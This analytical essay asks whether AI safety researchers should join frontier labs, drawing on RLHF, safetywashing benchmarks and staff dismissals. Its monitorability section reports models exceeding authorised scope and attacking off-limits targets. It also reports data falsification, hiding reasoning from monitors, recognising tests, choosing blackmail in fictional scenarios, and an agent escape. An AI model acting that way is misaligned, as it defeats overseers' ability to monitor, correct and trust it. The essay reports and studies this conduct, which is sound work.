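Rotblat's original reason for joining resembles the one that many worried people at Anthropic give: somebody worse may get there first. His colleagues' behaviour suggests that people who join for this reason may find other reasons to stay once it no longer applies. Saunders hoped that in the 1940s he would have left as Rotblat did. He thinks anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop, and keep checking how close their rivals really are. For a researcher at Anthropic, those conditions might include a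 large lead over other companies, or good evidence that OpenAI would handle superintelligence about as carefully.

Rotblat's situation differed from that of today's AI safety researchers in several ways. He learned that the rival he feared had given up on building a bomb, whereas Anthropic's competitors are still racing. He was also helping to build the bomb, which makes him a better precedent for Coxon than for an alignment researcher. And the bomb threatened mainly the people its owners chose to attack. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten its owners too, so it matters less who builds it first, and the case for racing is weaker than it was in 1944.

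Rotblat's departure also did nothing to stop the bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima less than eight months later. Scientists who stayed and objected had no more success. Leo Szilárd petitioned President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender before using the weapon, but Saunders notes that the petition never reached Truman. Rotblat's example supports leaving as a matter of conscience, but it is not evidence of what happens when a scientist leaves and tells the public why.

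### Gardiner and "arming the future"

The argument that researchers should prepare for a world without a pause has a parallel in climate policy. Some scientists want to study geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. They mostly agree that cutting emissions would be better, but governments have made little progress and may not make much more. A future generation could then have to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe. Geoengineering might be the lesser evil, but that generation could use it safely only if research began early.

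The philosopher Stephen Gardiner criticised this "arm the future" argument in a 2010 essay, though he didn't claim that all such research was wrong. He objected that its proponents treat the failure to cut emissions as a fact of nature, when they or their governments are often the ones failing. He thought the argument deserved suspicion because it appeals to anyone who would rather avoid a sacrifice. Its proponents also assume, without argument, that research is what the present generation owes the future. People who knowingly leave their descendants with a terrible choice might instead owe them compensation, or a much greater effort to prevent the choice from arising. And someone who rightly chooses the lesser evil may still bear a moral stain if her own conduct made the choice necessary.

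These objections apply well to frontier companies. A company that says "there will be no pause, so we must prepare" is one reason there is no pause. It is in Procrastinate's position, and Gardiner's suspicion is appropriate. The objections apply less well to a researcher at a university or non-profit who has argued for a pause and has no power to impose one. She is closer to a climate scientist who campaigned for lower emissions for years before studying geoengineering. An alignment researcher inside a company falls between the two. She resembles a geoengineering scientist at an oil company, whose work may be valuable but whose employer has an obvious use for it.

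The two fields also differ in whether the best policy would make the research unnecessary. If governments cut emissions enough, they may never need geoengineering. A pause in AI development would still leave a need for alignment research, since most people who want a pause want it partly to give that research more time. Unless humanity gives up superintelligence for good, somebody will have to learn how to make it safe. An alignment researcher can therefore defend her work without predicting that the best policy will fail, which a geoengineering researcher usually can't.

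Her employer can't use that defence for the rest of its business. Gardiner's argument suggests that a company that defends itself by saying a pause is unachievable owes the public more than a safety team. It might owe support for laws that would restrain it, money for researchers it doesn't control, and an honest account of how its own decisions helped make a pause unachievable.

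## Whether safety research reduces the danger or feeds the race

An alignment researcher can answer Gardiner's objections only if her research makes AI safer, and some people who share her fears think much of it makes AI more dangerous. The dispute is mostly about prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning today's kinds of models using today's kinds of training methods. Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) summarises both sides. Critics say these methods probably won't work on superintelligence, but that companies need them before they can release a model. In their view, the research therefore speeds up the companies without adding safety, and reduces the chance of an early accident that might frighten people into a pause. Defenders say researchers are learning things that may help with superintelligence. At the least, they say, the research could let people safely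 use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and put it to work on alignment.

Critics argue that safety research might feed the race in several separate ways, and one project can do all of them or none. It might make models more useful and so speed up development, or remove an obstacle to releasing them. It might give companies a reputation for care that weakens the demand for regulation. It might also suppress the visible failures that could persuade people to stop.

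### More useful models: the case of RLHF

Critics' favourite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, which often isn't what the user wanted. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

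P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The method works for qualities that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as politeness.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to train an AI system to act in ways that people judged to be good. He expected simple versions to run into trouble eventually, because people can't judge everything and a deceptive system might do harm before anyone noticed. But he wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study those problems and build better methods from it. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF and by one estimate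 had 100 million monthly users two months later.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it unhelpful, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He expected that companies would underestimate their models for a while and then catch up abruptly.

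One critic replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when the critic explained that total investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. If RLHF deserved half the credit, it would account for four to eight weeks of the critic's estimate.

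They also disagreed about how much RLHF had added. Christiano thought OpenAI's model trained with RLHF was a real but modest improvement over an earlier one trained on highly rated answers. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users soon after its launch in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others replied that Microsoft might have just trained it badly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, but the critic was right that a method that improves average answers only slightly can be worth a lot if it also prevents rare, embarrassing ones.

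Another commenter argued that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The harm and benefits are easier to compare if both are measured in time. If RLHF brought dangerous AI six weeks closer, everyone else's safety work lost six weeks, so RLHF was worthwhile if it advanced alignment by more than the whole field would have managed in those six weeks. On Christiano's estimate of a few days, RLHF was almost certainly worthwhile. On the critic's figures, it was worthwhile only if later alignment research depended on it, and nobody has measured how much it did.

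### An obstacle to release

A company may hold a model back until it behaves well enough to sell. Anyone who fixes GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorised scope, for example, will make it easier for OpenAI to release a similar model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the company's safeguards as preparation for release. When the original Astra came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* told customers they could delegate tasks to the model more confidently because it was better aligned.

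The usual reply is that the company would have released the model anyway, in a more dangerous state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster if released without safeguards and a 1% chance if released with them. If the company would release it regardless, the safeguards remove three percentage points of risk. But if there were an 80% chance that the company would hold the model back without safeguards, the risk without them would be only 0.8%, and the safety work would raise it to 1%. In this example, the work reduces the risk only if the chance of holding the model back is below 75%.

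OpenAI's record supports both sides, since it released Astra despite outside testers' uncertainty but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The calculation also undervalues safety work if holding a model back only delays its release by a few weeks, because the model will then reach the public with or without its safeguards.

### A reputation for care

A company can gain an undeserved reputation for safety without lying, by presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for this practice and asked whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect how capable it is.

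They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the test scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences among the models. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Spearman's correlation, is

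ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) If the models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
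| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −28% to −43% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the safety benchmarks at the top of the table were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its scores on them simply by training a larger model.

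More capable models did *worse* on the benchmarks at the bottom. General progress is unlikely to explain an improvement on one of these, so the improvement is better evidence that safety research achieved something.

How closely a safety measure correlates with capability can depend more on the metric than on the subject. Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 20% and 96% with accuracy on the same test. The second measure also improves when a model is right more often. A correlation across models also can't show what a particular safety method does to one model. Companies that spend heavily on capability may also spend heavily on safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself did nothing for safety.

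Later work mostly supports the warning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. It is often the only bias test companies report for new commercial models, and Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting a version of it as a measure of safety. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, so a company can choose the one on which its model does best.

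*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. One was how readily a model refused requests. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a developer could raise some safety scores by making a model refuse more requests of all kinds.

How a benchmark counts mistakes can affect whether safety scores track capability at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test in which models judge whether records of other AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. The models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with how often they recognised a safe record. The test's headline score had a worse fault, because it could reward a model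 for calling every record unsafe. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). Here π was 0.527, so such a model would score 0.69, higher than five real models that could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

These studies show that companies have plenty of material for a misleading account of their safety. They didn't test whether legislators believe such accounts or regulate less because of them. Safety research can also hurt a company's image by giving outsiders a way to check its claims, as these studies do. Ren and colleagues wanted every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which would make the simplest kind of safetywashing easy to spot.

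### Fewer visible failures

If safety training removes every small failure, people may get no warning before a large one. RLHF adds to this worry because it trains models to avoid whatever looks bad to the people judging them, and some dangerous behaviour looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that if companies didn't have RLHF, they would hide the same faults with cruder methods. His reply better explains how researchers could still get a warning than how the public could, since the public sees only the finished product.

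Researchers can provoke AI failures in a laboratory and publish them, which Christiano counted among the most useful kinds of alignment research. Relying on accidents would be a poor alternative, because nobody can ensure that an accident is frightening enough to change policy but does little harm.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning, and OpenAI afterwards built a test around it. The company gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. With safeguards switched off and reasoning effort at its highest, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target 55.4% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI's technical report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI has removed a danger if Astra would behave equally well outside the test. But Astra may have behaved well only because the situation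 looked like a test, in which case OpenAI has mostly removed the behavior that would have warned people about the danger.

### Whether the methods hold for stronger models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model behaved better but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. Monitoring this reasoning is one of OpenAI's main checks on its models.

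The improvements were large. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. In simulated office work, the share of cases with a harmful, unintended outcome fell from 18.8% to 3.4% without special instructions about asking permission, and from 8.0% to 3.0% with those instructions, which users get by default. On a benchmark from the outside firm Gray Swan, attackers who hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

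Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning. Astra also had more control over what it wrote. When OpenAI gave models rules about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time in passages of about a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Greater control makes the reasoning a less reliable record of what produced the model's behaviour. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning, but it based this largely on tests in which it told the model to try. It found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

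OpenAI said it was still investigating why this control had increased, but was quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts the company's claim that recurrent depth, a new technique, had little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability. Recurrent depth generally means running a model's internal layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the work can happen without appearing in its written output.

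Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

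The loss of monitorability also makes the coding result harder to interpret, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 57, a reduction of 30% rather than 53%. The improvement would disappear entirely only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems a large gap, so some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI also found 57% fewer serious flags when it left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

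The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. The result suggests that Astra follows an explicit limit much more reliably than one it has to infer. The institute also found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research without being asked to.

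Models don't automatically become safer as they become more capable. Wang and colleagues found that, among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more general knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44, though they described all their findings as exploratory. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, noted preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%.

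Astra is more capable than Sol and still behaved better on most of OpenAI's tests, so general progress alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The Anthropic experiment with automated researchers is also encouraging, since its methods kept working on larger models. But people had already identified the failures studied in that experiment, and OpenAI mostly tested for failures it knew to look for. Nobody has shown that these methods would prevent a new kind of failure in a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

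OpenAI wrote that if monitorability kept falling, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a further decline beyond an unstated limit unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. For now, safety training is improving the behaviour that companies can measure, while one of their main ways of checking that behaviour is getting worse.

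### How kinds of research differ

The four harms don't fall equally on all safety research.

| | Makes models more useful | Makes release easier | Improves the company's image | Hides failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training methods** | Often | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| **Evaluations** | Rarely, unless developers train towards them | If the model passes | Yes, if the company chooses the tests | If they give false reassurance |
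| **Interpretability** | Possibly | If it supplies reassurance | Yes | Rarely |
| **Published evidence of danger** | Rarely | No, it usually makes release harder | Sometimes, by showing candour | No, it exposes them |

Of all safety research, work on training methods can do the most to reduce the danger and the most to speed up the race. To find a method's net effect, a company could train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and compare how much useful work each does and how each behaves in tests designed after training had finished. Outsiders could then estimate how much extra investment the more useful copy would attract, and how much sooner advanced AI would arrive as a result. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment might bring it one or two weeks closer. The method is worthwhile if it moves safety forward by more time than that. Researchers would have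 to judge this partly by whether the method still works on the next model.

Evaluations reduce danger mainly by changing what companies do. A company could give an outside body its release date and planned safeguards before testing begins, and the body could later compare these plans with what the company did. If tests repeatedly find problems and the plans never change, the evaluations probably provide little besides reassurance. The outside body should also count delays that prevented no harm, because a test that blocks harmless models somewhat weakens the case for testing.

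Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. Ren and colleagues left this field out because it had no well-established benchmarks. A blind trial could measure its value. One team would secretly train faults into some models, and other teams would look for them with or without interpretability tools. The tools help if the teams that have them find more faults and raise fewer false alarms. Someone would then have to weigh that benefit against how often capabilities researchers use the same discoveries to build stronger models. The potential benefit is growing as models' written reasoning becomes less informative, and OpenAI is now investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead.

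Published evidence of danger looks safest by these four standards, though a commenter on Christiano's post argued that building a convincing example of a dangerous AI system could advance capabilities. The political benefit of such evidence is fairly easy to test. Researchers could brief a randomly chosen half of a group of legislative advisers on a new finding and later compare which policies the two halves support. They could run the same test on managers at AI companies, whose decisions would reveal more than their survey answers.

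Halberstadt argued that if she turns down an alignment job at a frontier company, somebody equally talented will take it and concentrate on releasing the current model. A commenter disagreed, saying that companies sometimes leave such jobs empty or fill them with noticeably weaker candidates. If Halberstadt is right, she contributes mainly by choosing different projects from the ones her replacement would choose, rather than by being good at the job. The company may not give her that freedom, so she should find out before she accepts.

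## Whether safety researchers change what their companies do

A researcher may pick better alignment projects than her replacement would have, but she still needs her company to act on the results. Halberstadt expects employees to have far more influence over a company's decisions than outsiders do. If employees fail to change those decisions, Halberstadt adds, one who resigns will reach a wider audience than someone who never took the job.

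### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints are harder to ignore when managers believe the person complaining might leave. But the people who care most about an organisation's quality often leave first, so it loses its best critics.

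Hirschman also described a trap for people whose organisation harms the public. An official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war, so he may stay in the hope of preventing something worse. As the policy deteriorates, he becomes more convinced that the government needs him. A safety researcher can fall into the same trap, since quitting won't protect her from a misaligned superintelligence. If she treats every sign of recklessness at her company as another reason to stay, nothing the company does could persuade her to leave.

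A safety researcher at an AI company can try to get the company to adopt her research, object internally, inform outsiders such as evaluators or legislators, refuse a task, act together with colleagues, or leave and say why. Only leaving is what Hirschman called exit, though refusing a task comes close.

### Research that a company has to pay for

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to align superintelligence. According to the wording Zach Stein-Perlman quoted, the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to that problem over four years. People usually describe this as a promise to give the team 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but it did not cover computing power secured later and was not for that team alone. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 10% of its capacity after one year and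 2.5% after three.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team that month, ten months into the four years. Pressure from inside the company failed here under unusually good conditions, since OpenAI had promised the compute publicly and Sutskever had co-founded the company. But OpenAI had not said how much it would provide in any particular year, so nobody could identify exactly when it broke the promise.

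Researchers with less standing have to look for changes that are easier for their company to accept. In one online discussion, people imagined ten safety-minded staff at a careless company with a thousand researchers. An optimist guessed that the ten might obtain 3% of the computing power by proposing things that managers could justify on other grounds, such as monitoring how staff use the models. A sceptic guessed 0.3%, because he thought almost every useful measure would change other employees' workflow. He conceded that the company might accept monitoring that checks the models' activity afterwards without delaying anyone. OpenAI did adopt expensive monitoring in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that managers may not want safety research until there has been an incident.

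A company can also prevent its researchers from publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance staff in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

Safety researchers seem to find it easier to refuse a task than to change their company's policy. One OpenAI safety researcher said they had pledged not to improve RLHF or write rules for how models should behave, and had passed up many chances to do such work. The refusals kept the researcher's own work away from capabilities, but there is no sign that OpenAI did less capabilities work. A critic replied that anyone who avoids every contribution to capabilities will also avoid most useful alignment work.

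### A letter that executives could sign

Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and *Pacing the Frontier* was safer than most because company leaders signed it too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter.

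Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that, in response, OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

These endorsements are weak evidence that staff changed their employers' minds. *Pacing the Frontier* addresses its only request to the US government, not to the companies. Anthropic had already called for a similar mechanism in June. Altman suggested in an interview that week that AI development might have to slow down, and he linked the idea to the models whose escape OpenAI had just disclosed.

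The signatories also disagreed with one another. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what form the tools for pacing should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company, thought the letter helped to establish common knowledge. Many people may privately think that companies need a way to slow down together, but until they say so openly, none of them can count on the others. Common knowledge could matter even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. In the stag hunt with Zarkesh's distrustful companies, holding back was the better choice for a player only if it thought its rival was more than about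 41% likely to do the same. A letter that raised that estimate from 35% to 45% would make holding back the better choice. The actual letter probably had a smaller effect, because signing it required so little of people.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two months later, three OpenAI employees who had objected to specific decisions lost their jobs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

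Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment, worried that new model designs would let AI systems do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

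Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt helped METR read the logs. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information.

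OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach beyond what the three had described in public. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said what the information was.

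The researchers say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing. Korbak wrote that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

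Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the accusations now seemed false, and that OpenAI had most likely been angry about the leak and fired some people close to it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the stated reasons were so weak and varied that they were probably pretexts. The public evidence doesn't support that much confidence. OpenAI may hold evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets, and one investigation could find three people breaking different rules. But the company could have told each of them privately in writing what they had done, and by their account it didn't. Even Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

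Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining staff have to guess which conversations are safe. Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help a company that had a real leak, because it could show which rule an employee had broken.

OpenAI has had similar disputes. In 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In February 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against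 a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three researchers, in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour its promise of outside safety monitors. OpenAI said it agreed that monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry. It later disclosed a trial in which staff from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI had promised outside monitors before the dismissals, so the letter probably reminded the company of that promise more than it changed the company's mind.

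Complaining internally can also make it riskier to leak the same concern later. Alexander warned that an employee who does both is easy to identify. Companies also check how often each person opened a leaked document, because somebody agonising over whether to disclose it tends to reread it. He recommended that employees considering a leak first contact Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice.

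### Bargaining across companies

Alexander's main proposal, in November 2026, was for worried employees to organise. He didn't think they needed a formal trade union. American labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. An employer may not fire people for joining such a group, planning demands with it or striking over those conditions. The law would cover some safety demands, such as protection for whistleblowers or enough staff for safety teams. It might also cover opposition to recursive self-improvement, which would automate the researchers' jobs. Employees could strike over other safety issues, but without legal protection against dismissal.

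He thought scarcity would protect the researchers better than the law would. By his estimate, good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and no company wants to lose dozens at once. If, for illustration, each departure costs a company $30 million, forty researchers can threaten it with a loss of $1.2 billion. To avoid that loss, a rational company would accept outside audits that cost $100 million, but not a halt that cost $20 billion. Winning the halt would take a threat from almost 670 researchers. Losing a whole team at once probably costs more than losing the same people one by one, so fewer researchers may be enough. Still, employees have a much better chance of winning audits than a pause.

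Organised employees might also make agreements that their companies can't. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build one first. The staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse the same work. If both groups refuse, neither company has to fear that the other will build it first. Alexander argued that competition law treats agreements between groups of workers more leniently than agreements between companies. He admitted that this example was close to the limit of what is legal, especially if it looked like a private deal between the two chief executives, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

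The law generally doesn't protect supervisors either, and many of the most valuable researchers manage other people. It also doesn't cover staff outside the United States, including those at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power they have when they act together. After the board removed Altman, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, Transformer reported. Many threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. But their demands and threats to leave also pushed three directors focused on AI safety off the board. Several of the best-known safety researchers, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. Employees acting together will pursue safety only if enough of them want to, and those with valuable shares may prefer that the company keep racing.

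A small group can be useful even if it only checks whether a company keeps its promises. Alexander pointed out that executives struggle to make believable commitments partly because nobody inside the company can enforce them. If the Superalignment researchers had belonged to an organisation with a right to see how OpenAI allocated its computing power, they could have complained about their share within the first few months.

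### What followed the resignations

People who leave publicly hope that politicians, the public or their former employers will respond. The results have varied a great deal.

| | Attention | Political response | Changes at the company | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI departures, 2024** | Wide press coverage | US senators wrote to Altman | New safety committee, assurances about former staff's shares | The attempt to remove Altman |
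| **Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026** | Brief | None known | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason |
| **Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026** | Over 115 million views | Prominent politicians called for regulation | Amodei called for a slower pace and outside evaluators | The Hugging Face attack, AI's success in mathematics |
| **David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026** | An essay and a long interview | None clearly due to him | None known | Coxon's resignation, the three dismissals |

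Within weeks of the departures of May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The committee still existed in October 2026, when the three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to it. A job board that many people in AI safety use also stopped listing OpenAI jobs except those in information security and direct safety work.

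The departures also weakened voice inside OpenAI, much as Hirschman would have predicted. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI might have reorganised in the same way if nobody had left, but more people would have been there to argue.

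Many of the researchers who left kept working for companies in the race. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, which helped a competitor that many safety researchers trusted more. Someone who had spoken to many people who left the leading companies over caution said that most went because they found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, rather than in protest. Others counted about six people who publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Managers learn much less from a departure when the person doesn't explain it.

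Sharma's case shows why a change at a company after a researcher resigns isn't enough to prove that the resignation caused it. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and he warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and from several connected crises, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). Later that month Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but nobody thinks his letter caused that. The same caution should apply when a company makes a change that the departing researcher would have welcomed.

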